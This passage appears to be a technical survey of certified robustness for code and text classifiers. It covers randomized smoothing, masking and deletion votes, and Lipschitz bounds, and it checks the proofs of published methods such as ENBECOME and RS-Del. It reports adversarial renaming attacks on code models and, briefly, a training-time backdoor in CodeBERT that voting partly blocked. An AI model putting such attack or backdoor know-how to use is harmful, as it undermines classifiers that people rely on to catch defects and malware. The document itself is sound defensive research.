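The most important choice is $k$, the number of names left visible. Levine and Feizi used the same $k$ for every image, but programs differ in how many names they have. Keeping five of 40 names can certify a prediction against up to four renamings, while keeping five of seven can't certify it against any. RanMASK, by Zeng and colleagues, instead hides a fixed proportion of words. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) found that RanMASK needed a well-chosen proportion to resist attacks and lost more accuracy than other defences.

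Accuracy under attack is a poor guide to choosing $k$. On AG News, a RanMASK model that hid only 5% of the words classified 68.6% of articles correctly under the TextFooler attack, while one that hid 90% classified 51.9% correctly. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the base model's scores instead of counting votes, accuracy was 13.2% and 47.3%, respectively. TextFooler looks for words whose replacement slightly lowers the correct class's score, but when only 5% of the words are hidden, a single replacement barely changes the vote. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) similarly reports that a model with random hiding resisted attacks best with a single random copy and became more vulnerable with more copies. This suggests that the randomness had mostly disrupted the attack.

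Zeng and colleagues also tried hiding the words to which a language model assigned low probability. On SST2, this raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 12.9% to 23.4%. But the proof does not cover this version, because changing one word can affect which other words the method hides.

The base model needs training on copies of programs with randomly hidden names, ideally with the same $k$ as the vote. *RS-Del* (2023), which introduced a method based on random deletion, reports that smoothing generally performs poorly with conventionally trained models.

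More copies give a tighter bound, but with diminishing returns. With $\alpha = 0.001$, a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies gives a lower bound of 0.993, and 10,000 copies give 0.9993. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes computing time as the main weakness of the approach. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a substitute that needs less computation than the full certificate, but its error rate holds on average over inputs instead of for each one.

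One set of votes should pick the class and a separate set should bound its share. Otherwise the procedure favours a class that the sample overrepresents by chance, which can double the error probability when there are two classes. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to pick the class, then drew 100,000 more for the bound. On a test set, deciding in advance to certify the correct label avoids the extra sample.

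The certificate covers the vote over all possible hidden copies, but a deployed model may use only a sample of them. An adversary who stays within the certified radius can push the certified class's true share of the vote close to one half, where a sample of 100 copies would often give the wrong class. Cohen and colleagues make the model abstain when the vote is close. On unaltered ImageNet images, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. When a program has few names, the model can avoid the problem by classifying every hidden copy.

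The table lists signs that one of these choices has gone wrong.

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| k is at least half the number of names | No certificate covers even one renaming, however clear the vote |
| k is too small | Accuracy is no better than with all names hidden |
| Too few copies | Certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero at some radius, although many votes are unanimous |
| The same votes pick the class and bound its share | A base model that answers by coin toss gets certificates more often than α allows |
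| The base model never trained on hidden copies | The vote is much less accurate than the base model on ordinary programs |
| Placeholders reveal something about the names | Renaming a hidden variable changes the hidden copy |

Placeholders that leak information are especially dangerous because certified accuracy can still look normal. A developer can check for leaks by renaming some variables, hiding those variables in both the original and renamed programs, and comparing the results character by character.

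## Checking a published certificate for code models

ENBECOME, which Han and colleagues published in March 2026, applies majority voting to source code. In their tests, it made renaming attacks much less successful. But the proof behind its certificates contains two errors, and the reported radii seem to be one too high. Nobody seems to have published a check of the proof, so the counterexamples and corrected figures below are new calculations.

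### How ENBECOME votes

ENBECOME makes 100 random copies of a program. In each copy it picks 90% of the identifiers and inserts, replaces or deletes characters in their names. In a function with seven identifiers, it edits six. The parameter `inverse` might become `invrse` in one copy and `inverpse` in another. ENBECOME then runs the base model on each copy, without retraining it, and takes a vote over the outputs.

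To compute a radius, let $p$ be the share of all possible copies that the base model assigns to the correct class. The 100 votes give a lower bound $\underline{p}$ and an upper bound $\overline{p}$ on this share, with $\alpha = 0.001$. ENBECOME then tries $r = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ renamed identifiers and tests whether

$$\underline{p} - \Delta\,\overline{p} > \tfrac12.$$

The formula in the previous section gives $\Delta$, the probability that a random copy leaves at least one of the $r$ renamed identifiers unedited.

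Han and colleagues define $k$ in this formula first as the number of names that ENBECOME edits and later as the number it leaves unchanged. Only the second definition fits the proof. They also seem to have used the second, because under the first, $k$ would count six of seven names, the test would fail at the first renaming, and the average radius could not be as high as they report.

### Measured resistance to attacks

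Han and colleagues compared ENBECOME with SPACE and RoPGen, two earlier defences that retrain the model. The MHM and ALERT attacks rename identifiers, while CODA also changes the code's structure. The base model was CodeBERT. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Task and attack | No defence | SPACE | RoPGen | ENBECOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, MHM | 36.12 | 23.40 | 20.50 | 8.80 |
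| Defect detection, ALERT | 46.80 | 29.85 | 21.47 | 8.74 |
| Defect detection, CODA | 44.39 | 28.64 | 23.34 | 11.70 |
| Clone detection, MHM | 8.71 | 5.76 | 2.19 | 0.95 |
| Clone detection, ALERT | 17.73 | 10.64 | 3.92 | 1.36 |
| Clone detection, CODA | 38.10 | 21.03 | 10.51 | 1.68 |

The average success rate fell from 42.43% to 9.74% on defect detection and from 21.51% to 1.33% on clone detection. Han and colleagues give RoPGen's clone-detection average as 3.52%, but its three figures average 5.54%, so ENBECOME's advantage over RoPGen on that task is larger than they report.

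The defence barely changed accuracy. Accuracy on clone detection stayed at 96.72%. On defect detection, the results show a rise of 0.29 points, from 61.86% to 62.15%, although the abstract lists a drop of 0.29%.

ENBECOME also lowered the attack success rate on other datasets, from 32.10% to 1.93% in function classification and from 81.53% to 17.12% on CodeChef, a set of programs labelled by whether they ran correctly. Accuracy on CodeChef fell by 4.26 points. Han and colleagues also tested a backdoor, a pattern planted during training that makes the model answer wrongly whenever the pattern appears. Voting reduced the backdoor's success rate from over 96% to 9.30% on clone detection, but only from 91.55% to 42.31% on defect detection.

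These measurements do not depend on the theorem, so they stand even if every certificate is invalid. However, an attack designed for ENBECOME might do better than the ones in the table. As with RanMASK, part of the resistance may arise because voting hides the small changes in score that many attacks follow.

Voting is slower than using the retrained models. ENBECOME took 0.724 seconds per program for defect detection and 1.535 seconds for clone detection, while the other two defences took between 0.010 and 0.016 seconds. These times exclude making the copies, which Han and colleagues count as preparation. Making them took 1,328 seconds for 1,000 defect-detection programs and 1,365 seconds for 1,000 clone-detection programs. A new program would need its own copies, so the full time per program is about 2.1 seconds for defect detection and 2.9 seconds for clone detection.

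### The reported radii

On defect detection, Han and colleagues report an average radius of 1.63, for functions with an average of 6.55 identifiers. On clone detection, the average radius is 2.39 and the average number of identifiers is 8.20. They also divide each program's radius by its number of identifiers, which gives averages of 29% and 31%.

The first figure, 1.63, is an average, so it doesn't guarantee protection for any particular program. If half the programs had a radius of 3 and the other half a radius of 0, the average would be 1.5, but half the programs would have no protection. According to the abstract, however, the figure means that an attack that changes up to 1.63 identifiers can never succeed.

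The radii also seem to be one too high because ENBECOME's procedure, like RanMASK's, returns the first $r$ that fails the test. Han and colleagues correctly limit the guarantee to fewer than $r$ changes when they describe the algorithm, but elsewhere they treat it as covering $r$ changes.

How much the defect-detection average should fall depends on how Han and colleagues counted programs that the vote misclassified. It falls to about 0.6 if they left those programs out, and to about 1.0 if they counted them as zero, because then only 62% of the programs lose one. The corrected average for clone detection is about 1.4 either way.

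The 29% figure is another reason to suspect this mistake. A hundred unanimous votes give a lower bound of 0.933, so the test can pass only if $\Delta$ is below about 0.433. $\Delta$ is never smaller than the share of names the adversary changes, provided at least one name stays unedited in each copy, so a certificate can cover at most 43% of a program's names. But if misclassified programs count as zero, an overall average of 29% means the correctly classified ones average 47%, which is above this limit. Adding one to every radius would explain the excess, but so would leaving misclassified programs out of the average or using a rounding rule that edits every name in short functions.

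Han and colleagues used ALERT to repeat the defect-detection test with other base models. StarCoder and CodeLlama are large language models for code from 2023. Each cell in the second and third columns gives the figure without ENBECOME, then the figure with it.

| Base model | Accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Reported radius | Reported share of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 64.31 / 63.10 | 79.11 / 25.46 | 1.43 | 17% |
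| CodeBERT | 61.86 / 62.15 | 46.80 / 8.74 | 1.85 | 22% |
| CodeT5 | 64.20 / 63.61 | 77.88 / 13.32 | 1.61 | 22% |
| StarCoder | 50.14 / 49.01 | 86.54 / 30.04 | 1.74 | 24% |
| CodeLlama | 48.16 / 45.75 | 68.74 / 28.65 | 1.02 | 13% |

The vote works with models far too large for the bounds in earlier sections. But StarCoder and CodeLlama were right only about half the time on a yes-or-no question, so even a sound certificate would mostly apply to guesses. CodeBERT's radius and share also differ from the main results (1.63 and 29%), and Han and colleagues do not explain why.

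### Edited names still show what they were

The first error concerns what information the base model can get about a hidden name. Han and colleagues adapt the proof from the previous section, which works only if a copy contains no trace of the hidden names.

But ENBECOME only edits the characters of those names, and an edited name usually still resembles the original. If the adversary renames `inverse` to `CPUArchState`, copies of the original program contain names such as `invrse`, while copies of the renamed program contain names such as `CPUArcState`. The base model can therefore give different answers for the two sets of copies, even though the proof treats the name as hidden.

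An extreme example shows how badly the guarantee can fail. Suppose a function has seven identifiers, none longer than eight characters, and each edit changes one character. The base model labels code "free of defects" if any name has more than ten characters and "defective" otherwise, so every vote on the original is "defective". Renaming one identifier to `CPUArchState`, which has 12 characters, puts a name of at least 11 characters in every copy. Every vote then changes, although the theorem allows one renaming to change at most one seventh of them.

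The proof requires the random replacement name to have the same distribution whatever the old name was. Editing more characters doesn't necessarily achieve this, because a few edits to a short name and a few edits to a long one can produce two sets of names that don't overlap.

In an experiment that fits this objection, Han and colleagues varied the share of names that ENBECOME edits and measured ALERT's success rate.

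| Names edited | Accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 47.0 |
| 30% | 63.1 | 10.2 |
| 60% | 63.1 | 9.4 |
| All | 62.9 | 9.1 |

When ENBECOME edits every name, no original name stays visible, so $\Delta$ is zero for any number of renamings. The theorem would then rule out every attack that only renames identifiers. ALERT is such an attack, yet it succeeded 9.1% of the time. This result does not conclusively contradict the theorem, because the success rate counts every altered program that the model gets wrong, including any that the vote would have misclassified without the attack. Some votes may also have been so close that a new random sample reversed them.

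Because of this error, none of the published radii has a valid proof. The predictions may still be stable, and the low attack success rates suggest that many are.

### Two probabilities multiplied

The second error would remain even with perfect placeholders. Let $A$ be the event that the base model classifies a random copy of the original program correctly, and $B$ the event that the copy shows at least one identifier that the adversary will rename. Only copies in which both events happen can cost the correct class a vote. Han and colleagues bound their share by

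$$\Pr(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \Pr(A)\,\Pr(B) = p\,\Delta.$$

The two sides are equal if the events are independent, but nothing in the method makes them independent. If the model relies on particular names, it is more likely to be right when those names are visible, and an adversary would choose exactly those names.

Suppose a function with a bug has the identifiers `buf`, `len`, `src`, `dst`, `ptr`, `i` and `tmp`. Each copy shows one of these names and replaces the other six with placeholders. The base model answers "defective" exactly when the visible name is one of the first five. It is right on five of the seven possible copies, so $p = 5/7$.

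For two renamings, $\Delta = 2/7$, and the product rule gives

$$\frac57 - \frac57 \times \frac27 = \frac{25}{49} \approx 0.51.$$

This is more than one half, so the rule certifies the prediction against any two renamings. But if the adversary renames `buf` and `len` to names the model doesn't know, only `src`, `dst` and `ptr` still produce a correct vote, so the share of correct votes falls to 3/7 and the prediction changes.

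The previous section's bound subtracts $\Delta$ itself. It gives 4/7 for one renaming and 3/7 for two, so it certifies only one renaming. This is correct because renaming any single identifier leaves at least four correct votes.

There are 21 pairs of identifiers that the adversary could rename. The table assumes that the new names are all unknown to the model.

| Pair renamed | Number of pairs | Correct votes left | Prediction |
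|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the five useful names | 10 | 3 of 7 | Changes |
| One useful name and one other | 10 | 4 of 7 | Stays the same |
| `i` and `tmp` | 1 | 5 of 7 | Stays the same |

Averaged over all 21 pairs, the share of correct votes left is exactly 25/49, as the product rule gives. Each copy shows at least one renamed identifier for a fraction $\Delta$ of the possible choices of $r$ identifiers, so the share of correct votes at risk, averaged over those choices, is always $p\Delta$. The product rule thus gives the average for an adversary who picks identifiers at random. An adversary who picks them deliberately can always put at least that many votes at risk, and usually more.

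The mistake may come from RanMASK, where Zeng and colleagues used the same product in their experiments, but only as an approximation. *MaskPure* does the same. Han and colleagues made the product part of the theorem.

### How much the second error matters with 100 votes

Sampling hides most of the second error at ENBECOME's default setting. In the seven-name example, the model would classify about 71 of 100 random copies as "defective". The lower bound on that share would be about 0.55, too low for ENBECOME to certify one renaming. It would need about 31,000 samples before it typically certified two renamings. A developer who instead classified all seven copies exactly would encounter the error immediately.

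If placeholders removed the first error, the second would raise the probability of a false certificate at 100 votes from 0.1% to roughly 0.3% in the worst case. With 1,000 votes, the lower and upper bounds are much closer together, and the probability of a false certificate exceeds 50% for the least favourable programs.

The published formula for the upper bound $\overline{p}$ also has a small error. It gives the correct bound for one vote fewer than the model received, which makes hardly any difference with 100 votes.

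Correcting the second error, in the product rule, would change few of the published radii, but the first error leaves all of them without a proof.

### Repairing the certificate

To repair the proof, ENBECOME would have to replace the edited names with something that reveals nothing about the originals, and use the test

$$\underline{p} - \Delta > \tfrac12.$$

Placeholders are the simplest replacement. The alternative is to draw each new name at random from a fixed list. The list must leave out names still in the copy, to avoid clashes, but not the original names that ENBECOME has just hidden, because the available choices would then depend on them. Under this rule, two programs that differ only in their hidden names produce any given copy with the same probability, as the proof requires.

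Placeholders would probably give larger radii than random names, as Levine and Feizi found that hiding pixels in images gave larger radii than replacing them with random values. With about 10% of the values in an ImageNet-sized image left unchanged, hiding the rest preserved over twice as much information as randomizing them. At least half of their ImageNet test images had a certificate against changes to 16 pixels, compared with one pixel for the random-value method. That method also counted each colour of a pixel separately, which made its guarantee even weaker.

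The choice of placeholder may matter less. When Levine and Feizi filled hidden pixels in handwritten digits with the average grey instead of a special code, the median radius fell only from eight pixels to seven. They explain that the grey was still easy to tell apart from the black and white of the digits. For code, a name that programmers would never use should work the same way.

Changing the formula would make the test only slightly stricter at 100 votes. For a function with seven identifiers and one visible name, the corrected test needs at most two more correct votes than the published one for any given radius.

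Using the placeholders would take more time, because the base model would probably need training on programs with hidden names. ENBECOME would then lose its main practical advantage, which is that it works without training. On defect detection, retraining took about 37 minutes for SPACE and 39 hours for RoPGen, two other defences. A developer who can only query a model through an online service might not be able to retrain it at all.

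The effect on accuracy of replacing every name with a placeholder is unknown. Editing every name lowered CodeBERT's accuracy on defect detection by only 1.2 points, but edited names are still partly readable. Placeholders remove that information, so the loss could be larger. If a retrained model lost only about a point, the developer would not need a vote.

Han and colleagues link to a code repository, which should show whether their experiments used the edits and formulas described in the paper. No later version or reply addressing either error seems to have appeared.

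### Random renaming without a certificate

Random renaming can also be useful without a proof. *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (Tian, Chen and Zhang, 2023) introduced CodeDenoise three years before ENBECOME. CodeDenoise uses random renaming only to flag predictions that are probably wrong.

CodeDenoise makes as many variants of a program as the program has identifiers, each with one randomly chosen identifier renamed. If most variants get a different label from the original program, it treats the original prediction as suspect. It then uses the model's attention weights to rank the identifiers by their influence on the prediction. Starting with the most influential, it replaces names with ones suggested by a second model, which Tian and colleagues trained on programs that the first model classified correctly. It stops when the prediction changes.

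In one example, a model classified a bubble sort as a selection sort. The program contained a variable called `a1_selection`, and renaming it `count` corrected the prediction. Tian and colleagues also tried 20 random names for the variable, but none of them corrected the prediction.

CodeDenoise was tested on 18 models, made by training each of CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on six datasets. On average, it corrected 21.91% of the wrong predictions and made 0.09% of the correct ones wrong, taking 0.48 seconds per program. In a smaller test on defect prediction, it flagged 90.59% of the programs that ALERT had altered and corrected 56.17% of them.

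The vote worked well as a warning but poorly as a replacement for the prediction. When Tian and colleagues simply switched each flagged program to the majority label, they corrected only 1.47% of the wrong predictions on the defect data, compared with 20.92% for the full method. This is consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that voting made CodeBERT much harder to attack but hardly changed its ordinary accuracy.

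CodeDenoise's variants could not support a certificate. In a program with seven identifiers, each variant renames one and leaves six unchanged, so a name changed by an adversary would remain in six of every seven variants. CodeDenoise also excludes every name already in the program, including the one being replaced, when it picks a new name, so its choices depend slightly on the old names. Neither is a fault in a method meant only to flag suspicious predictions, and Tian and colleagues do not claim a guarantee.

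## Certificates counted in inserted, deleted and replaced tokens

A vote over hidden names can protect a prediction against renaming, but not against an extra line of code. RS-Del, a 2023 method, protects against both by deleting random tokens instead of hiding names. The experiments below use Windows program files and English text. Nobody seems to have published a certificate of this kind for a source-code model, so the figures for source code are calculations.

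### Edit distance

The edit distance between two sequences, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. For example, `i ++ ;` becomes `i += 1 ;` in two edits, by replacing `++` with `+=` and inserting `1`.

Token edit distance suits inputs of varying length. Inserting `if (0) { int v = 0; }` at the start of a function shifts every later token but counts as only 11 insertions.

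### Why random deletion covers every edit

RS-Del makes many copies of the input, deletes each token independently with probability $p$, classifies what remains of each copy, and takes a vote. Deletion alone also protects against insertions and replacements, because the original and edited inputs become identical once the tokens that differ are deleted.

In the earlier example of `i ++ ;` and `i += 1 ;`, the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both programs in the same order is `i ;`. If random deletion removes `++` from the first program, or both `+=` and `1` from the second, what remains is a random part of `i ;`, with the same probabilities in both cases. The base model's predictions on these copies therefore also have the same probabilities, whichever program the copies came from.

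In general, let $x$ have $a$ tokens outside the longest common subsequence and the altered program $x'$ have $b$. Let $\mu$ be the share of all copies of $x$ that vote for the predicted class, and $v$ the share among copies that have lost all $a$ tokens. Those copies make up a fraction $p^a$ of the total. Even if every other copy voted for the class,

$$\mu \le p^a v + (1 - p^a).$$

A fraction $p^b$ of the copies of $x'$ have lost all $b$ tokens, and their vote share is also $v$. Even if every other copy votes against the class, its share $\mu'$ on the altered program satisfies

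$$\mu' \ge p^b v \ge p^{\,b-a}\,(\mu - 1 + p^a).$$

An insertion adds one to $b$ and a deletion adds one to $a$. A replacement adds one to both, so the worst case for $r$ edits is $r$ replacements, which give $\mu' \ge \mu - 1 + p^r$. With two classes, the prediction is safe if this exceeds one half:

$$p^r > \tfrac32 - \mu.$$

This agrees with the theorem in *RS-Del*, although one line of the proof in its appendix has a minus sign that should be a plus. The table gives the largest $r$ for several values of $p$.

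| Deletion probability | Radius, unanimous vote | Radius, share 0.99 | Radius, share 0.9 | Tokens left of 500, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 66 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 134 | 101 | 2.5 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 673 | 510 | 0.5 |

The deletion probability matters far more than the vote share. No certificate can exceed the figure for a unanimous vote, even if the base model is perfect.

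The radius is larger if the adversary can only insert or only delete. With $p = 0.995$ and a share of 0.99, it is 136 for insertions alone and 780 for deletions alone. The paper's table of radii counts edits from the altered file back to the original, so its row for insertions applies to an adversary who deletes. A developer who used that row for inserted dead code would wrongly certify 780 insertions instead of 136.

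### Results on Windows malware

The RS-Del paper tested the method on malware detection, treating each program file as a sequence of bytes. The base model was MalConv, a small convolutional network that processes up to 2 MB of a file. One dataset, Sleipnir2, had 13,904 test files, about half of them malicious. Each certificate used 1,000 copies to choose the class and 4,000 to bound its vote share, with an error level of 5%.

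| Deletion probability | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Median certified radius (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 98.9 | None |
| 0.9 | 97.1 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 97.8 | 13 |
| 0.97 | 97.4 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 98.1 | 68 |
| 0.995 | 96.5 | 137 |
| 0.999 | 83.7 | 688 |

At $p = 0.995$, certified accuracy was 91% for 128 edits, and it must be zero beyond 138 edits. The median of 137 is the most that 4,000 unanimous votes can support, so the vote on a typical file was almost unanimous. On the larger VTFeed dataset, the method lowered accuracy more, from 98.9% to 92.1% at $p = 0.97$ and to 86.9% at $p = 0.99$.

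A detector can work even with 99.5% of the file missing. The researchers suggest that some signals survive deletion, such as the file's size or how often each byte occurs, and that others appear in several places. Each copy of a 250 KB file also keeps about 1,250 bytes, while a short C function would keep far fewer at the same deletion rate.

The certificates cover only weak attacks. Two of the tested attacks changed a median of 17 and 58 bytes in the file header, which is within the radius at $p = 0.995$, but they fooled even the undefended MalConv less than 1% of the time. The attacks that worked changed between 17 KB and 2 MB, and RS-Del had mixed results against them. For example, the success rate of the GAMMA attack, which adds sections copied from harmless programs, fell from 99.2% to 54.1% on Sleipnir2 but rose from 76.2% to 100% on VTFeed.

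Certification is also slow. With $p = 0.95$, certifying the Sleipnir2 test set took 65 hours on a graphics card, or about 17 seconds per file. The undefended model processed the whole set in five minutes.

### Voting over pieces of the file

A different kind of vote can certify robustness to much longer changes if they are all in one place. In *DRSM*, Saha, Wang and colleagues (2024) cut each file into windows of equal size, classify each window separately and take a vote. They call this de-randomized smoothing because it classifies every window instead of a random sample, which makes the certificate deterministic.

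If an adversary overwrites a block of $m$ bytes and each window holds $w$ bytes, the block can touch at most

$$\Delta = \lceil m/w \rceil + 1$$

windows. Each of these could switch sides, so the prediction is safe if the winning class leads by more than $2\Delta$ votes. (For the class that wins ties, a lead of exactly $2\Delta$ is enough.) With eight windows of 256 KB, a block of up to 255 KB can touch two, so a malicious file needs at least six of the eight votes.

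This version had an ordinary accuracy of 97.8%, compared with 98.6% for plain MalConv, and a certified accuracy of 40.9%. With 24 smaller windows, ordinary accuracy fell to 90.2% and certified accuracy rose to 54.0%. File size probably explains part of the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy. Windows that contain only padding don't vote, so a file shorter than 768 KB has at most three votes, too few for any certificate in the eight-window version.

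Saha and colleagues also include inserted bytes in their threat model, but their count of affected windows is wrong for insertions in the middle of a file, because one new byte near the start shifts the contents of every later window. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by padding the header and each section of the file to a whole number of windows. Content added between sections then fills separate windows, which can add votes but not change existing ones, so a lead of $\Delta$ is enough.

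For source code, one could give each function in a file its own window. A block of dead code, however long, would then affect one vote, but renaming an identifier used throughout the file could affect every vote. A majority vote is also a poor way to find a bug, because usually only one function contains it.

A later comparison suggests that neither kind of vote reliably improves resistance to strong attacks. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 malware detectors on the same data and scored them from 0 to 1 on detection under attacks of increasing size. Three of the team, including Gibert, had also worked on the padding method. MalConv scored 0.18 on its own, 0.14 with RS-Del and 0.11 with fixed windows. BBDNN, a stronger network, scored 0.79, 0.61 and 0.58 respectively. Two weaker networks did improve, one of them from 0.01 to 0.19 with fixed windows. These results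 are consistent with the certificates, because many of the attacks insert far more than the certificates cover. But they may overstate the certified models' resistance, since the team found it impractical to attack those models directly and reused attacks built against others. RS-Del also raised MalConv's prediction time on an ordinary processor from about 0.02 to 1.7 seconds.

### Limiting the effect of one edit

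LipsLev, the 2025 method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, computes a certificate without voting by bounding how much one edit can change a classifier's margin. If one edit can change the margin by at most $G$, then $k$ edits can change it by at most $kG$, so a margin of $m$ gives a certified radius of about $m/G$. Computing the radius takes a single prediction.

The method finds $G$ by multiplying together one limit from each layer. The embedding layer's limit is the largest change that one character can make to the network's input. The limit for a convolutional layer, which slides a window along the text, is the total size of the weights in that window. The last layer's limit is the largest difference between two classes' weights. During training, the method divides each layer by its limit, so $G$ is at most 1 and the margin can be read as a number of edits.

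The table gives percentages for the best-certified version of the model on each dataset, with edits counted in characters. The Fake-News results come from only 50 texts.

| Data | Ordinary accuracy | Exhaustive, one edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| IMDB | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 5.9 |
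| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 |

Certification took less than 0.02 seconds per text, while trying every variant took between 2 seconds and 20 minutes. The restricted training lowered accuracy a lot. On held-out SST-2 sentences, the restricted networks scored 63% to 67%, while a normally trained network of the same kind scored 89.0% but had no certificates. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 56%.

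The published limit is also too small for some insertions. Suppose "A" has the embedding 1 and "B" has −1, and a ten-character window has weights that alternate between 1 and −1. One edit can change an embedding by at most 2 and the weights have a total size of 10, so the theorem's limit on the change in the network's summed output is 20 per edit. In a long text that alternates between "A" and "B" except for one double "A", the nine windows that contain both letters of the double "A" contribute 20 in total after ReLU. Inserting a "B" between the two letters makes the text alternate throughout. Ten windows then contain the new letter, and five of them contribute 10 each, for a total of 50. One insertion has therefore changed the output by 30.

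The limit is correct for replacements, which don't shift other characters. But the AG News, IMDB and Fake-News models use ten-character windows, so their certificates against insertions and deletions have no valid proof. The certified figures for one edit are all below the exhaustive ones, so the table shows no false certificates, but individual texts could still have them. A corrected limit would be larger and would certify fewer texts.

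LipsLev does not cover transformers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that attention has no finite limit on how much its output can change relative to a change in its input, and that the tokenizer would need its own limit.

### From edits to renamings

Under an edit-distance certificate, each occurrence of a renamed variable counts as a separate edit, so renaming `s` in the 47-token function `av_fft_init` takes six replacements. The table shows how many tokens RS-Del would have to delete to certify some harmless changes, assuming a unanimous vote.

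| Change | Edits | Minimum share of tokens deleted | Tokens left of 47, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename `nbits` and `inverse` | 4 | 84.1% | 7.5 |
| Rename `s` | 6 | 89.1% | 5.1 |
| Rename all three | 10 | 93.3% | 3.1 |
| Insert `if (0) { int v = 0; }` | 11 | 93.9% | 2.9 |

A model probably could not find a bug in five random tokens. At $p = 0.995$, the best setting for malware, 79% of the copies of `av_fft_init` would be empty, so the vote would mostly reflect the class that the base model gives to an empty file.

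To certify $R$ edits, RS-Del can keep at most about $0.69/R$ of the tokens. However long the program is, the average copy can therefore contain only about seven tokens if the certificate covers edits to a tenth of the program, or about 69 if it covers edits to 1%.

An adversary who can insert dead code can always exceed the certified radius by inserting enough of it. At $p = 0.995$, no certificate can cover more than 138 token edits, and 13 copies of the block in the table add 143 tokens.

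A few choices could make better use of the available edits:

- **Delete whole C tokens.** If deletion happens before CodeBERT splits names into pieces, replacing `inverse` with `CPUArchState` costs one edit per occurrence, however many pieces the new name has.
- **Replace every variable name with the same placeholder first.** Renaming then costs nothing, and the whole radius is available for other edits. Numbered placeholders would not work as well, because one new variable near the start could change all the later numbers.
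- **Delete larger units.** The RS-Del researchers also deleted whole machine instructions and certified a median of 137 instruction-level edits at $p = 0.995$, with 96.8% accuracy. In source code, a one-line block of dead code would count as one edit if the unit were a line. But `av_fft_init` has only a handful of lines to delete.

The best deletion rate also depends on the program's length. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate for longer inputs so that each copy keeps a similar number of tokens. If about 50 tokens are enough for a prediction, a 500-token function could have a radius of up to 6 and a 5,000-token file roughly 68. The proof is more complicated than for a fixed rate because inserting a token changes the length and therefore the rate. On four English text datasets, the method increased the average certified radius by more than 50% and reduced accuracy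 by at most 2%. The printed procedure returns the first radius that fails its test, but the paper's text describes returning the last one that passes, so the reported radii could be one too high.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) certifies robustness to changes in 2,381 features computed from each file. It does not count edits to the file itself, so its certificates do not directly give the number of edits a detector can withstand.

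### Edits that change what the program does

An edit-distance certificate covers every sequence within the radius, including programs that don't compile and programs that behave differently from the original. *RS-Del* treats this as harmless, since it only makes the guarantee stronger than necessary. That is reasonable for malware, because a detector does little damage if it still flags a malicious program that an edit has broken.

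The same paper gives a reason for caution about using such certificates for other tasks. "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" each differ from "He likes cat" by one word, so a classifier certified on "He likes cat" against even one replacement must give all three sentences the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them.

Defect detection has the same problem. The repair from `av_malloc` to `av_mallocz` is a single token edit, so any certificate with a radius of at least one covers both the faulty function and the repaired one. Changing `<` to `<=` is also a single token edit, and it can introduce a bug. A useful defect detector could not satisfy a guarantee with a radius of 134 for `av_fft_init`. The function has 47 tokens, so 134 edits are enough to replace them all and add 87 more, and the guarantee would cover every possible function of up to 134 tokens.

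Small radii are less of a problem when editing a few tokens rarely changes the correct answer, as in deciding which of several known tasks a long program performs.

For defect detection, a developer might want certificates for only one class. A false guarantee of "defective" causes false alarms on repaired code, while a false guarantee of "free of defects" hides new bugs. RS-Del can favour one class by changing the share of votes it needs. If a class wins with a share above $\nu$ instead of one half, the condition becomes

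$$p^r > 1 + \nu - \mu.$$

On Sleipnir2 with $p = 0.995$, setting the threshold for "malicious" at 5% raised the median radius from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and lowered it from 137 to 10 for harmless ones. The researchers also adjusted the base model to keep false alarms at 0.5%, and the share of missed malware hardly changed. With the same threshold and $p = 0.9$, a defect detector could certify "defective" against up to 28 edits instead of 6, but could not certify "free of defects" against any edits.

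## Measuring what a certificate misses and what it costs

When a method certifies few inputs, either the model is fragile or the proof is too weak. Certified accuracy doesn't show which, so one also has to look directly for failures in the same model. Most of the measurements below come from English text and images, and the figures for source code are calculations.

### Measuring the gap

Start with the test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and run the certification method on each one. Then look for a member of $S(x)$ that changes the prediction. If the set is small enough, test all of it. If not, attack the model as strongly as the budget allows. Each input ends up certified, broken or undecided, and the undecided share is

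$$\text{attack accuracy} - \text{certified accuracy}.$$

The number of undecided inputs, which the method didn't prove robust and the attack didn't break, is an upper limit on how many robust inputs the proof misses. Some of these inputs are robust, but others have a failing variant that the attack didn't find.

Zhang and colleagues tested an LSTM with increasing limits on duplicated words and synonym substitutions. For limits of one to three, accuracy under attack exceeded certified accuracy by an average of 13.8 points. Checking every allowed rewrite showed that, on average, 8.2 of those points were robust inputs the proof failed to certify and 5.6 were vulnerable inputs the attack failed to break. For a limit of five, the gap was 25.9 points, and they could not check every rewrite. But a limit of five allows every rewrite that a limit of three does, so the exhaustive accuracy for three,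 61.9%, is also an upper bound for five. The proof therefore missed at most 20.2 points.

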